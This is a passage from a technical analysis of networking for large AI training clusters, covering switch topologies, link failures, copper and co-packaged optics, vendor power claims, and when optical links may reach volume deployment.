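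As a cluster grows, expert traffic falls along with the text per GPU, but the gradient exchange takes about as long as in a small cluster. At 16,384 GPUs the exchange takes nearly two thirds as long as the arithmetic, and at 100,000 it would take about four times as long as the arithmetic. A developer can postpone the problem by using larger batches or spreading each copy of the model over more GPUs, and the limits to both help determine the largest run a network can support.

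At 1,024 GPUs, doubling the scale-out speed would cut at most 0.2 seconds from a step that lasts more than ten seconds. At 16,384 GPUs, it would make training up to 1.24 times as fast if none of the exchange overlapped with arithmetic. That speedup equals 1.6 months of trend growth.

### How the estimate compares with measurements

Dividing bytes by link speed gives a minimum transfer time, because it leaves out congestion and the overhead of the protocol chips use to confirm and resend data. *Making Protocol Effects Explicit* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that this kind of estimate was 39% too low for a 256-megabyte all-reduce on a server with eight H200s.

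Measured times for expert traffic show a similar gap. In *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core*, a dispatch and a combine of 4,096 tokens across 64 GPUs took 1.4 milliseconds on GB200s, which have the same NVLink speed as GB300s. The same operations took 9 milliseconds on H100s, where the traffic has to leave eight-GPU servers. Before optimization, expert traffic took around 20% of DeepSeek-V3's training time inside an NVL72 and 40–60% on the H100s. In the worked example, forward-pass traffic that never overlapped with arithmetic would take 18% on NVLink and 66% on the scale-out network. The 66% is higher than the measured H100 share partly because the example sends a token separately to each of its experts, whereas Nvidia's software avoids some duplicate transfers between servers.

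Better scheduling recovered most of the lost time on the H100s. The software worked on two pieces of the batch at once, sending one piece's tokens while calculating with the other, which cut the waiting time from 30–40% of each step to less than 5%. But sending tokens during the calculations used some of each GPU's processing units, which made its main calculations about 20% less efficient. The benchmarks also gave every expert the same number of tokens, which rarely happens with real text.

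*DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek's 2026 report on a successor model, gives a rule for how much bandwidth is enough. It compares the 6 × width × d FLOP that an expert performs on one token, where d is the expert's internal width, with the 3 × width bytes that the links carry for that token. The ratio is 2 × d, or 6,144 FLOP per byte in the larger V4 model, so each GB/s of bandwidth can carry the traffic for 6.1 TFLOP/s of arithmetic without slowing it. At 900 GB/s, NVLink can support about 5,500 TFLOP/s, more than three times what Nvidia achieved on the GB300, but the scale-out link can support only about 610.

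DeepSeek expects little benefit from additional bandwidth above that threshold and advises chip designers against adding it. The rule assumes that transfers start instantly and overlap perfectly. Even so, it suggests that models of this kind would benefit less from faster links between GPUs in the same rack than from connecting more GPUs at the present speed.

### Racks joined by a tree of switches

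Nvidia's customers usually join their racks through layers of switches arranged as a tree. In a two-tier tree, each bottom switch uses half its ports for accelerators and half for links to the top switches. Each top switch has one link to every bottom switch. If every switch has R ports, the tree can therefore connect up to R²/2 accelerators at full speed. A third tier raises the limit to R³/4.

A switch can divide its total capacity into a few fast ports or many slow ones:

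| Switch capacity | Port speed | Ports | Accelerators in two tiers | Accelerators in three tiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51.2 Tb/s | 800 Gb/s | 64 | 2,048 | 65,536 |
| 102.4 Tb/s | 800 Gb/s | 128 | 8,192 | 524,288 |
| 51.2 Tb/s | 200 Gb/s | 256 | 32,768 | 4.2 million |
| 102.4 Tb/s | 200 Gb/s | 512 | 131,072 | 34 million |

Each tier of a tree network adds one link per accelerator, and an optical link needs a transceiver at both ends. If all the links are optical, 100,000 accelerators need 400,000 transceivers in a two-tier tree and 600,000 in a three-tier tree.

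*RailX* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a three-tier network adds 21.9% to the cost of a $3 million NVL72 rack, assuming $40,000 per switch and $2,000 per optical link. At the same prices, a two-tier network adds about 14%. Feng, Shen and colleagues propose a rival design, so they have a reason to make tree networks look expensive, but the difference between two and three tiers depends mainly on the number of parts.

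To stay at two tiers, developers can split each GPU's 800 Gb/s into four 200 Gb/s links and connect each link to a separate network, called a plane. At the lower speed, each switch has four times as many ports. OpenAI trained its recent frontier models on two-tier networks of this kind, according to *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (2026).

Scale-up domains also reduce the load on the upper tiers. In a rail-optimized tree, the first GPU of every rack connects to one set of switches, the second GPU to another, and so on. To reach a different set, a GPU first passes its data over NVLink to the GPU in its own rack that connects to that set. With 32 downward ports per switch, the bottom tier alone can join 256 GPUs in eight-GPU servers, or 2,304 in 72-GPU racks. A larger scale-up domain can therefore eliminate some of the optical equipment above it.

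### TPU pods in a torus

Google's TPU pods link most chips directly to their neighbors. In the TPU v4 generation, 64 chips form a cube with four chips along each edge. Links from the cube's faces connect it to other cubes, and the outermost links wrap around to the opposite side, forming a torus.

The links between cubes pass through optical circuit switches, which direct light from one fibre to another without converting it to an electrical signal. Operators set these paths at the start of each job, so they can choose a different torus shape each time and leave out a faulty cube. Unlike an ordinary switch, an optical circuit switch can't route each packet separately.

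The number of ports also limits size here. Each cube takes up two ports on each optical switch it uses, so Feng and colleagues calculate that 128-port switches can join at most 64 cubes, or 4,096 chips. Zhu and colleagues give the same figure for a TPU v4 pod, compared with 384 chips for Huawei's CloudMatrix and 72 for the NVL72.

A cube has 96 links leaving its faces, or 1.5 per chip. The optical switches need no transceivers of their own, so each chip needs 1.5 transceivers, compared with four to six in a tree. The links differ in speed, so these counts can't be used to compare cost per bit.

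A torus handles traffic between distant chips poorly because the data has to pass through many chips in between. If every chip sends equal amounts to every other, a torus with 16 chips along each edge can use only about a twelfth of its chips' total link capacity, while one with four along each edge can use a third. Gradient exchange suits a torus well because data can travel around rings of neighbors, but expert traffic has to stay within a small part of the pod. Google can cross-connect the links between cubes to improve this, but Feng and colleagues put the gain at less than a factor of two.

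### Arithmetic has grown faster than links

*Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects* (Madhavan, Carson and colleagues, 2026) reports that over ten years the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs grew 2,358-fold, or 2.2-fold a year, while NVLink bandwidth grew only 22-fold, or 1.4-fold a year. The presentation comes from Lightmatter, which sells optical links, and the comparison exaggerates the gap. The 2,358 figure matches the ratio of 4-bit arithmetic speed on the new Rubin to 16-bit speed on the P100 of 2016. Halving the precision twice accounts for a factor of about four, which leaves growth of some 590-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. Numbers with fewer bits can also reduce the amount of data the links must carry.

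After this correction, the ratio of arithmetic speed to link bandwidth still rose by a factor of 27. Utilization did not fall in proportion, because engineers reduced waiting by overlapping traffic with arithmetic, and Nvidia enlarged the scale-up domain from 8 GPUs to 72. By the DeepSeek rule, designers can also reduce waiting by giving experts a larger internal width, so that they do more arithmetic for each byte they receive.

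Software also complicates comparisons between generations. Nvidia describes the rise from 606 TFLOP/s on the GB200 to 1,648 on the GB300 as a nearly threefold gain in one generation. But *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* had already measured 1,048 on the GB200 and 1,233 on the GB300 with the same software, a difference of 18%. A forecaster who attributed the whole threefold gain to hardware would overstate the contribution of new chips and links.

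### Failures in large clusters

One broken link can stop an entire run, because the accelerators can't finish the training step without the data it carries. The developer then has to replace or bypass the link, reload the last saved state of the model and repeat the work done since that save.

Published failure rates for the link between a GPU's network card and its switch differ greatly. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that if each link fails once in five years on average, a 100,000-GPU job will have its first failure within half an hour. Alibaba measured a much lower rate in its production clusters, where 0.057% of these links fail each month, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). That is one failure per link every 146 years, or one every 13 hours across 100,000 links.

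The cost depends on how long recovery takes:

share of time lost ≈ time lost per failure ÷ time between failures

If each failure loses 30 minutes, including repeated work, one failure every 13 hours wastes about 4% of the run. Under the five-year estimate, the run would hardly make progress. The assumed failure rate therefore matters far more than the exact recovery time, and the measured rate deserves more weight.

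Most interruptions have causes other than the network. *SHIFT* (2025) reports that the network caused 15.8% of training failures at Alibaba (9.1% from network cards and 6.7% from optics) and 8.3% in Microsoft Azure's InfiniBand clusters. If both Alibaba figures apply to a 100,000-GPU run, the run would stop about every two hours, counting all causes, and lose a quarter of its time. Eliminating every network failure would increase its useful compute by about 5%, which is less than half a month of trend growth.

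*VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter. Status and Perspectives* (2026) suggests that more reliable optical links could cut the cost of training by about 50% by reducing restarts. This is doubtful, because network failures would have to account for about half the cost of training today, and Alibaba's and Azure's figures are both well below that.

Links can also fail briefly. In these failures, called link flaps, the connection drops and then returns, for example because dust has blocked the light in a pluggable transceiver. Flaps are far more common than permanent failures. For a simulated network of 64,000 endpoints, *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (2026) assumes ten flaps a minute, a worst-case rate derived from real clusters. In a simulation of 256,000 GPUs, flaps between GPUs and their switches lengthened the slowest exchanges by 53% when the network took 100 milliseconds to react, and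 by 260% when it took 300 milliseconds.

Networks with several planes can keep running through most flaps, because a GPU that loses one link still has three. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* reports that very few of the network failures during OpenAI's training on such networks stopped a job or slowed it much. The failures included a transceiver glitch that interrupted four links in quick succession during a 50,000-GPU run, and four cases in which operators had to reboot top-tier switches during a 75,000-GPU run. Flaps between switches did so little harm that OpenAI gave repairs a very low priority. A fault in the transceiver at the GPU's own network card still cuts all four links and can stop the run, but the paper describes this as rare.

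Older networks recover less well from link failures. *An Efficient, Reliable and Observable Collective Communication Library* (2025) describes a 24,000-GPU production cluster that lost many GPU-hours to these failures while its network had only one plane. Moving some network cards to two planes reduced idle GPU time by about 30%.

A link that slows down is harder to find than one that fails, and it can hold back a run for thousands of steps. In the worked example with 16,384 GPUs, a single scale-out link at half speed would lengthen the gradient exchange from 0.42 to 0.84 seconds, longer than the 0.66 seconds of arithmetic in each step. All the other GPUs would have to wait for that link.

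## Copper, pluggable and co-packaged optical links

Expert traffic runs well only on the fast links inside a scale-up domain, and the size of that domain depends largely on how far copper can carry a signal. At current speeds, copper reaches a meter or two. Light in a fibre travels much farther, but converting signals to light and back uses energy, costs money, and adds parts that can fail. These drawbacks depend heavily on the distance between the converter and the chip.

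### Why copper reach shrinks as links get faster

Nvidia's current NVLink sends about 200 Gb/s over each lane, a pair of copper wires. It uses four voltage levels, a scheme called PAM4, so each pulse carries two bits and a lane carries about 100 billion pulses a second. Faster pulses lose more of their strength over the same length of copper. At high frequencies, current flows only in a thin layer at the wire's surface, which raises the resistance, and the resulting loss grows roughly with the square root of the frequency. The insulation around the wire also absorbs some of the signal, and that loss grows in direct proportion to the frequency.

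Engineers measure these losses in decibels (dB). A loss of 10 dB leaves a tenth of the signal's power, and 20 dB leaves a hundredth. Losses in decibels add up along the path, so the longest possible cable is

cable length = (loss the receiver can tolerate − loss in boards and connectors) ÷ loss per meter of cable

*Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics* (Bernadskiy, Carson and colleagues, 2025) cites a 224 Gb/s design that tolerates 40 dB of signal loss (224 Gb/s is the raw rate of a 200 Gb/s lane). If the boards and connectors lose 20 dB and the cable loses 20 dB per meter, the cable can be one meter long. Doubling the pulse rate multiplies every loss by between 1.4 and 2. At 1.4, the boards and connectors lose 28 dB, and the remaining 12 dB allow 43 centimeters of cable. At 2, the boards and connectors lose all 40 dB, leaving none for the cable.

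The two 20 dB figures are only illustrative, but the result is close to published estimates. Bernadskiy and colleagues at Lightmatter put the reach of passive copper at about one meter at 224 Gb/s and expect tens of centimeters at 448 Gb/s. *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter* (Kohli and Teissier, 2026) gives just under a meter at 200 Gb/s. *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO) Book* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2026), from the analyst firm SemiAnalysis, gives two meters at best.

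Engineers can extend copper's reach and bandwidth somewhat. Chips that rebuild the signal extend a 200 Gb/s cable to about three meters but use extra energy. Nvidia's Rubin doubles NVLink bandwidth to 14.4 Tb/s per GPU without faster pulses by sending data both ways over the same wires at once. Co-packaged copper runs well-insulated cables directly from the chip package, avoiding the lossy circuit board. Patel and colleagues think it could make 448 Gb/s lanes practical within a rack.

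Because the cables are so short, every GPU in a copper scale-up domain has to sit close to the switches. An NVL72 rack contains more than 5,000 copper cables totaling 3.2 kilometers, or about 64 centimeters each. Nvidia has therefore enlarged its domains by packing more GPUs into a rack. Its Kyber rack will hold twice as many packages as the NVL72, which makes it harder to deliver power and remove heat.

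Google's TPU pods and Huawei's CloudMatrix already use optics for this purpose, in Huawei's case with pluggable modules. Nvidia chose copper for the NVL72 in large part to save power. Pluggable modules for the rack's internal links would have used 20 kW of its 120 kW budget, according to an Nvidia figure that Bernadskiy and colleagues quote.

### A bit's path through a pluggable transceiver

Inside a processor, data moves over hundreds of slow lines. A circuit at the chip's edge, called a SerDes (serializer/deserializer), merges them into a few fast lanes. Each lane runs through the chip package and across 15–30 centimeters of circuit board to a socket in the front panel, where the transceiver plugs in. The signal loses about 22 dB on the way, so less than 1% of its power arrives.

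A digital signal processor (DSP) in the transceiver rebuilds the pulses and corrects errors. A driver circuit then applies the clean signal to a modulator, which varies the brightness of laser light. The light enters a fiber, where it loses less than 0.3 dB per kilometer. In the transceiver at the other end, a photodetector turns the light back into a current, an amplifier strengthens it, and another DSP prepares it to cross the board to the receiving chip.

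The usual measure of efficiency is energy per bit, in picojoules (pJ, trillionths of a joule). Multiplying pJ/bit by terabits per second gives watts. Kohli and Teissier count 3.5 pJ/bit to get the signal to the transceiver and 10 pJ/bit inside it, for a total of 13.5. Bernadskiy and colleagues count 5 and 16, for a total of 21. Patel and colleagues put an 800 Gb/s transceiver at 16–17 watts, which is about 21 pJ/bit before counting the processor's SerDes. The higher total is therefore probably closer to the modules that data centers use today.

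The DSP accounts for about half of an 800 Gb/s module's power. Linear pluggable optics (LPO) leave it out and rely on the processor's SerDes to send a signal clean enough to drive the light directly. APNIC's *Co-Packaged Optics* (2025) puts the saving at 30–50% of a normal transceiver's power. It also reports the view of Andy Bechtolsheim, co-founder of the switch maker Arista, that linear modules use about as much power as co-packaged optics at 1.6 Tb/s and avoid much of the complexity. But the signal still has to cross the board, and doing that without a DSP gets harder as speeds increase.

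### Moving the optics beside the chip

In co-packaged optics (CPO), the manufacturer puts the modulators, photodetectors and their circuits into a small optical engine and mounts it in the same package as the switch chip or accelerator. This shortens the electrical path from tens of centimeters to tens of millimeters or less and reduces the loss from 22 dB to about 4 dB. The link no longer needs the DSP in the transceiver, and designers can use a simpler SerDes that consumes less power.

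*Co-Packaged Silicon Photonics Switches for Gigawatt AI Factories* (Shainer, 2025) describes Nvidia's version, which uses a microring modulator, a tiny loop of silicon beside the silicon channel that carries the light. Light at one wavelength leaves the channel and enters the ring. A small voltage shifts that wavelength, so the electrical signal can switch the light on and off. Temperature also shifts the wavelength, and a change of a few degrees is enough to disturb the link. The engine therefore needs heaters and control circuits to keep each ring tuned as the chip beside it heats and cools.

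The laser stays outside the package because lasers are the parts most likely to fail and they age faster when hot. A removable module at the front of the switch sends steady light through a fibre to the optical engine. The light loses power at each connector, so the laser has to be stronger than one mounted beside the modulator. Nvidia's external lasers each supply four lanes, so a switch needs a quarter as many lasers as it would with one per lane.

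An optical engine can also send several wavelengths through one fibre, so designers can add bandwidth without speeding up every lane. Copper does not offer this option. Lightmatter's design uses up to 16 wavelengths per fibre.

Near-packaged optics (NPO) are a compromise between pluggable modules and CPO. The optical engine sits on its own small base close to the chip package, and a technician can detach it from its socket. The signal crosses more copper than in CPO but much less than it would to reach a pluggable module at the front panel. Yi and Wilkerson (2026), in *3D optoelectronics and co-packaged optics*, argue that such designs keep most of the benefit of a short electrical path while making heat and repairs easier to manage. Patel and colleagues are less enthusiastic about a related design that mounts the engine directly on the circuit board, because it is nearly as complex as CPO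 and saves less power.

### The options compared

The table's lower energy figures come from Kohli and Teissier, and the higher ones from Bernadskiy and colleagues. Both groups promote optical designs that compete with ordinary CPO, so they have a reason to make it look inefficient.

| | Passive copper | Pluggable with DSP | Linear pluggable | Near-packaged | Co-packaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
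| Energy per bit, including the SerDes | 5 pJ | 13.5–21 pJ | 10–13 pJ | No comparable figure | 8–12 pJ |
| Reach | 1–2 m | 500 m to 2 km | About 500 m | Similar to pluggables | 500 m to 2 km |
| Bandwidth per millimeter of chip edge | 0.4 Tb/s | 0.4 Tb/s | 0.4 Tb/s | No comparable figure | About 1 Tb/s, with 4 Tb/s planned |
| Latency | Lowest | Highest, because of the DSPs | Medium | Probably close to co-packaged | Low |
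| Cost per 1.6 Tb/s at the switch | Lowest | About $1,000 | Less, since the DSP is 20–30% of parts cost | No comparable figure | About $500 to make, $1,100–1,250 to buy |
| Repair | Replace the cable | Swap the module | Swap the module | Detach the engine | Swap the laser; an engine fault may cost the whole package |

Optical links can easily span a data center. *Co-design of Silicon Microring Modulator beyond 200 Gb/s per Lane* (2026) gives a range of one meter to two kilometers for scale-out links, and up to ten kilometers across a campus.

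Bandwidth per millimeter matters because data leaves a chip at its edge, and HBM takes up much of that edge. The long-reach SerDes that drives a copper cable or a pluggable module carries about 0.4 Tb/s per millimeter. Optical engines on the package can reach about 1 Tb/s per millimeter. TSMC plans to place them on the same layer of silicon wiring as the chip, which would allow about 4 Tb/s per millimeter. Copper links would be hard to scale that far because they would need much faster lanes or many more of them.

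The cost row follows a calculation by Patel and colleagues for a 144-port Nvidia switch. Transceivers would cost about $72,000, while the optical engines and lasers that replace them cost $35,000–40,000 to make. With Nvidia's usual margin, the customer would pay $80,000–90,000 for those parts. Patel and colleagues estimate that CPO can still lower the cost of a whole three-tier network by 31%, but this saves only 3% of the cluster's cost. The same money would buy 3% more accelerators, or about a week of trend growth.

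The links differ less in latency than a reader might infer from the table. NVIDIA claims that removing the DSPs cuts network latency by up to 10%. Bernadskiy and colleagues put latency at 2–10 microseconds in a scale-out network and 100–250 nanoseconds in a scale-up domain. Light takes about 5 nanoseconds to travel through a meter of fibre, so a 30-meter link adds 150 nanoseconds each way. A scale-up domain that spans several racks will therefore have higher latency than a single rack, however good its converters are.

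The main practical objection to co-packaged optics (CPO) is that they are harder to repair. Technicians can pull out a faulty pluggable transceiver without disturbing the other links. In Nvidia's first CPO switch, they can replace any of 18 laser modules, but the rest of the optical path is inside a sealed package. If an optical engine is packaged with an accelerator, its failure could mean replacing both.

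But CPO seems to fail less often. Meta ran 15 of Broadcom's CPO switches in a laboratory for about 11 months and found an average of 2.6 million device-hours between failures, compared with 0.5–1 million for pluggable modules. Converge Digest reports that Meta still does not know whether it will lose a whole switch when one port fails. Such losses could outweigh the lower failure rate. Suppose CPO ports fail a fifth as often as pluggables and every repair takes equally long. The CPO network would then lose more port time than a pluggable one if more than about 6% of CPO failures took down an entire 64-port switch.

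For training, the stakes are modest either way, since optical faults cause few of the failures that stop runs.

### What the vendors claim

The largest claimed power savings come from companies that sell the switches. NVIDIA claims five times better network power efficiency for its Spectrum-X switches, which entered full production in 2026, based on 25 watts per port with pluggable transceivers and 5 watts with co-packaged optics. An earlier NVIDIA post, *Scaling AI Factories with Co-Packaged Optics for Better Power Efficiency*, claimed a 3.5-fold improvement, based on a drop from 30 to 9 watts per interface.

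Both comparisons leave out the electricity that the switch chip uses to route data. Lambda's *Unbox one of NVIDIA's first co-packaged optics switches with us* gives figures for a complete switch in Nvidia's other line, Quantum-X. The standard version draws 7.0 kW, about 1.8 times as much as the CPO version's 3.95 kW. Lambda is a cloud company that works closely with Nvidia, so it is unlikely to be biased against Nvidia's products.

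According to PIC Magazine's *Broadcom delivers 51.2T co-packaged optics Ethernet switch*, Broadcom claimed in 2024 that the optical interconnect in Bailly, its 51.2 Tb/s CPO switch, was 70% more power-efficient. The figure does not apply to the switch as a whole. This claim has better support than Nvidia's, because Meta measured the same product. Its optics used 5.4 watts per 800 Gb/s, compared with about 15 watts for a pluggable module, a saving of nearly 65%. Broadcom took part in that study, but Meta is a customer with no obvious reason to exaggerate.

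The saving is smaller when the SerDes is included. Replacing DSP modules with CPO cuts the energy per bit by 41% on Kohli and Teissier's figures in the table above, and by 43% on those of Bernadskiy and colleagues. Replacing linear pluggables with CPO saves only 8–20%, which gives some support to Bechtolsheim's argument.

### How many more accelerators the saved power can run

Suppose optics take a share s of a site's power, and CPO cuts that part by a fraction r. Each accelerator, together with its share of the network and cooling, then needs only 1 − s × r as much power as before. The site can therefore run more accelerators on the same supply:

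extra accelerators = s × r ÷ (1 − s × r)

If optics used 8% of a site's power and co-packaged optics cut that by 70%, the site could run 5.9% more accelerators on the same total power. At the trend of fivefold growth per year, training compute grows by that much in 13 days.

The real share is probably about half that. For 200,000 GPUs in GB300 NVL72 racks on a three-tier network, Patel and colleagues estimate that the computing equipment draws 435 MW, including 17 MW for the transceivers, so s is 3.9%. The share for the whole site should be similar, because both the optics and the other equipment need cooling.

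They put r at 73% for one link end, where CPO uses 4–5 watts instead of 16–17. But CPO switches don't replace the transceiver at the GPU's end of the link. In *From Blackwell to Feynman* (2026), Counterpoint Research expects Nvidia's Rubin systems to use linear pluggables there. A three-tier tree has six transceivers per GPU, one of them at the GPU. With that one left in place, r falls to 61% and the total saving to 2.4%, close to the 2% that Patel and colleagues calculate with their own model of the cluster.

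| Estimate | Site power saved | Extra accelerators | Trend growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration: 8% share, 70% cut | 5.6% | 5.9% | 13 days |
| Transceiver share and cut per link from Patel and colleagues | 2.9% | 2.9% | 7 days |
| Their cluster model, three tiers | 2% | 2.0% | 5 days |
| Their cluster model, reduced to two tiers | 4% | 4.2% | 9 days |
| Lambda's switch figures | 4.9% | 5.1% | 11 days |

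The benefit attributed to CPO in the two-tier result includes the effect of removing a layer of switches. Nvidia's CPO switches make it easier to remove that layer because they have many ports, but OpenAI's multi-plane networks already have only two tiers.

Lambda's own figure is higher than the one in the table. For a cluster of 41,472 GPUs, it calculates that CPO frees 4,392 kW, enough for 3,137 more GPUs, or 7.6%. But it divides the saving by 1,400 watts, the rating of the GPU alone. Including the rest of the equipment raises the power per GPU to about 2,175 watts, based on Patel and colleagues' totals, and reduces the gain to about 5%. Even that may be too high, because Lambda's saving comes to 106 watts per GPU, while Patel and colleagues attribute only 85 watts to all the transceivers. Part of Lambda's saving must come from elsewhere in the switch, or the two estimates use different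 hardware. Lambda also warns that CPO does not automatically increase the number of GPUs a site can install.

Nvidia's Shainer gives a larger share, saying that the optical network draws power equal to 10% of "compute resources" and that the transceivers in an AI data center with 100,000 servers draw 40 MW. The Next Platform's *Nvidia Weaves Silicon Photonics Into InfiniBand And Ethernet* attributes the 40 MW to 2.4 million transceivers. At six per GPU, that would be 400,000 GPUs with 100 watts of optics each. That is 10% of the power of a 1,000-watt GPU but less than 5% of the 2,175 watts a GPU needs with its supporting equipment, so the 10% figure probably compares the optics with the GPUs alone.

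Shainer's slides also advertise about three times as many GPUs for the same power. That label is on a chart of the power used by network optics, so it means that CPO could connect three times as many GPUs with the power that pluggable optics use now. The GPUs themselves would still need three times as much electricity.

All of these gains also assume that the site has more accelerators than it can power. In 2026 chips appear to be scarcer than electricity, and a developer that can't buy more accelerators can't use a spare 2% of its power to increase training compute.

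### Optics inside the scale-up domain

Replacing copper with optics in the scale-up domain would increase power use. Copper needs about 5 pJ/bit, or 72 watts for a GPU with 14.4 Tb/s of NVLink bandwidth. CPO at 8–12 pJ/bit would need 115–173 watts, which is 43–101 watts more per GPU, and the switches at the other end would also need more power. CPO's 2% saving in the scale-out network is about 44 watts per GPU, so optical scale-up links could cancel out the entire saving.

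Better engines might remove this penalty. Lightmatter claims 4.3 pJ/bit for a design that stacks the processor on top of the optics. Kohli and Teissier estimate that arrays of small lasers, each running at only 32 Gb/s, could bring the total to about 0.75 pJ/bit, because slow lanes need neither a DSP nor PAM4. Both figures come from advocates of the designs, and the laser-array figure is a projection from separate components. Even with these engines, replacing 5 pJ/bit copper would save at most 61 watts at each GPU's end of the link, or less than 3% of the power that the GPU and its supporting equipment need.

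Optical links justify their extra power use because fibre can join accelerators in different racks. Nvidia's planned NVL576 uses copper within each of eight racks and CPO between them. With distance no longer a constraint, the number of switch ports limits how many GPUs can be joined. If every GPU connects to every switch in a single layer, switches with 512 ports can join 512 GPUs, about seven times as many as an NVL72 rack holds. More expert traffic could then stay on fast links, and the domain would have more memory for a single model.

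Only these bigger domains could have a large effect on forecasts. Bernadskiy and colleagues model a 2.7-fold speedup in training from using domains of 512 GPU packages instead of 144. That speedup would equal more than seven months of trend growth. But they also give the optical system more than twice the bandwidth per GPU, and Lightmatter sells the technology, so the gain from domain size alone is likely to be much smaller. Even a 1.1-fold speedup would equal about three weeks of trend growth, more than any of the power savings in the table.

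## When optical links will arrive in volume

A roadmap usually gives one date for each product, but four dates matter to a forecaster: the announcement, the first shipment, volume production, and when a large share of installed clusters has the technology. Forecasters can estimate the last date from how long similar products took to go through these stages, then allow for the delays that are common with new hardware.

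### Measuring the lags on racks that have shipped

Nvidia announced its NVL72 rack in March 2024. The first customers received racks around the end of that year, and volume deliveries followed in the first half of 2025. By October 2026, Nvidia and Oracle had reported that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, released that September, on a cluster of more than 100,000 Blackwell GPUs at Abilene. The model came out about 30 months after the rack was announced and 21 months after it first shipped. These lags are upper limits on the time from a new rack to the first model trained on it, because OpenAI or its competitors may have trained earlier models on the same kind of rack. At about 2,175 watts per GPU, 100,000 GPUs draw about 0.22 GW. A one-gigawatt site would hold about 460,000, a scale developers began to reach only in 2026.

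Rubin's first production shipments came about a year and a half after Dean's April 2025 forecast, which already included it. Rubin seems to have moved faster when counted from January 2026, when Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, presented it, but it was on Nvidia's roadmap long before that. Production shipments brought in nearly $20 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026). That was about 19% of Nvidia's data-center revenue for the quarter.

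Rubin was also easier to deploy than a new kind of link would be, because it uses the same Oberon rack design as Blackwell, with copper inside. The largest cloud companies got Rubin systems running in about a month, half the time they needed for the previous generation, according to Nvidia figures in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). The NVL72 is a better comparison for optical links because it introduced a new rack design.

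Other figures for installation time are much longer. Nvidia claims that its factory-built containers will cut deployment at a prepared site from six months to as little as 14 days. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia GTC Berlin Keynote* quotes Huang as saying that the time will fall from four to five months to about one. A slow starting point makes the containers look better, and Nvidia's own one-month figure suggests that the largest developers are already much faster than that starting point.

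Installed clusters change more slowly than new ones. If yearly shipments of compute grow by a factor g and operators retire nothing, the past year's shipments make up this share of the total:

1 − 1/g

At the recent growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, 60% of the compute installed at the end of a year was added during that year. If a technology is in 10% of new accelerators in its first year, 30% in its second and 50% in its third, it will be in 38% of all installed compute by the end of the third year. The installed share runs about a year behind the share of new shipments.

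### Scale-out CPO

Nvidia announced its CPO switches in March 2025. By July 2026 it was shipping the Spectrum-X version to selected partners, and Broadcom was making limited shipments of Bailly, according to *NVIDIA and Broadcom Begin Volume Ramp of CPO Switches* (2026) by the Taiwanese market-research firm TrendForce. TrendForce called this the start of mass production but expects the market's volume to ramp up only in 2027–2028. Its *NVIDIA Compute Architecture Paves the Way for Scale-Up Optical Interconnects* (2026) puts CPO at just 0.5% of the optical modules used in AI data centers in 2026. A product can be in mass production, meaning that its factory has settled on a final process, and still have almost no effect on the average cluster.

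Lambda has one of the early installations, which uses Quantum-X CPO switches to connect 10,000 GPUs in GB300 NVL72 racks, according to ServerNews' *Lambda развернула CPO-коммутаторы NVIDIA Quantum-X* (November 2026). The cluster is about a tenth the size of the one that trained GPT-6 Astra, and it came 20 months after Nvidia announced the switches.

TrendForce thinks CPO's share of modules could reach 35% by 2030. At a steady growth rate, the share would have to grow 2.9-fold a year from 0.5%, reaching 1.4% in 2027, 4% in 2028 and 12% in 2029. New technologies often follow an S-curve, in which the ratio of new to old grows by a constant factor each year. That gives almost the same path, with 5% in 2028 and 14% in 2029.

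The 35% is a share of modules, which also has to be converted into a share of clusters. Because the transceiver at the GPU stays pluggable, CPO covers five of the six link ends per GPU in a three-tier tree and three of the four in a two-tier tree. If all of the 35% were in scale-out networks, 42–47% of new scale-out networks would use CPO.

TrendForce's sales forecasts are harder to use. Its *Optical Interconnects Become Critical to AI Factory Expansion* (2026) forecasts that CPO and NPO sales will grow from about $100 million in 2025 to over $39 billion in 2030, when pluggable transceivers would bring in nearly $26 billion. But in November the firm forecast $84.1 billion for pluggables in 2027 alone, according to 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：預估2027年AI網通與互連產值將達2,798億美元*. Either pluggable sales will fall by about 70% in three years or the two pluggable figures cover different products, so a market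 share calculated from both forecasts would be meaningless.

Whether scale-out CPO becomes common in 2028 or 2030 makes little difference to training compute, because the power it saves is worth at most about two weeks of trend growth.

### What NVL576 and NVL1152 mean

The date for scale-up optics matters more, but Nvidia has used the name "NVL576" for two different machines. In 2025, it meant a single Kyber rack with 576 compute dies in 144 packages. In 2026, it meant eight Oberon racks, each with 72 two-die packages. The newer system has 1,152 dies, twice as many as the older one.

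The two versions still get mixed up. *Только одна стойка ускорителей Nvidia Kyber Ultra NVL576 будет потреблять 600 кВт* (2026), a news item from November, describes one 600 kW rack with 576 accelerators and CPO links. Its power and performance figures match the 2025 design, but the optical links belong to the 2026 one. "Kyber Galaxy" could also be confused with the Kyber rack. The Straits Times' *Nvidia debuts space supercomputer amid scrutiny of Jensen Huang* (2026) describes it as a smaller version of the Rubin NVL72 for use in space, so a launch of Kyber Galaxy in 2027 would not mean that the Kyber rack had arrived.

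Patel and colleagues expected Nvidia to build the eight-rack NVL576 only in small numbers for testing. They thought the links between racks were much more likely to use CPO than pluggable modules, because pluggables had made an earlier Blackwell version far too expensive.

Patel and colleagues expect volume production of scale-up co-packaged optics (CPO) to begin with NVL1152, which joins eight Kyber racks of Feynman GPUs. Nvidia's roadmap puts Feynman in 2028. Huang told analysts that NVL1152 would be "all CPO," but Patel and colleagues think copper will remain inside each rack. They also expect Nvidia to sell Feynman in copper-only racks of 72 and 144 GPUs, which could let many customers buy Feynman without scale-up optics.

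| Product | Announcement | First shipment | Volume production | Large share of clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
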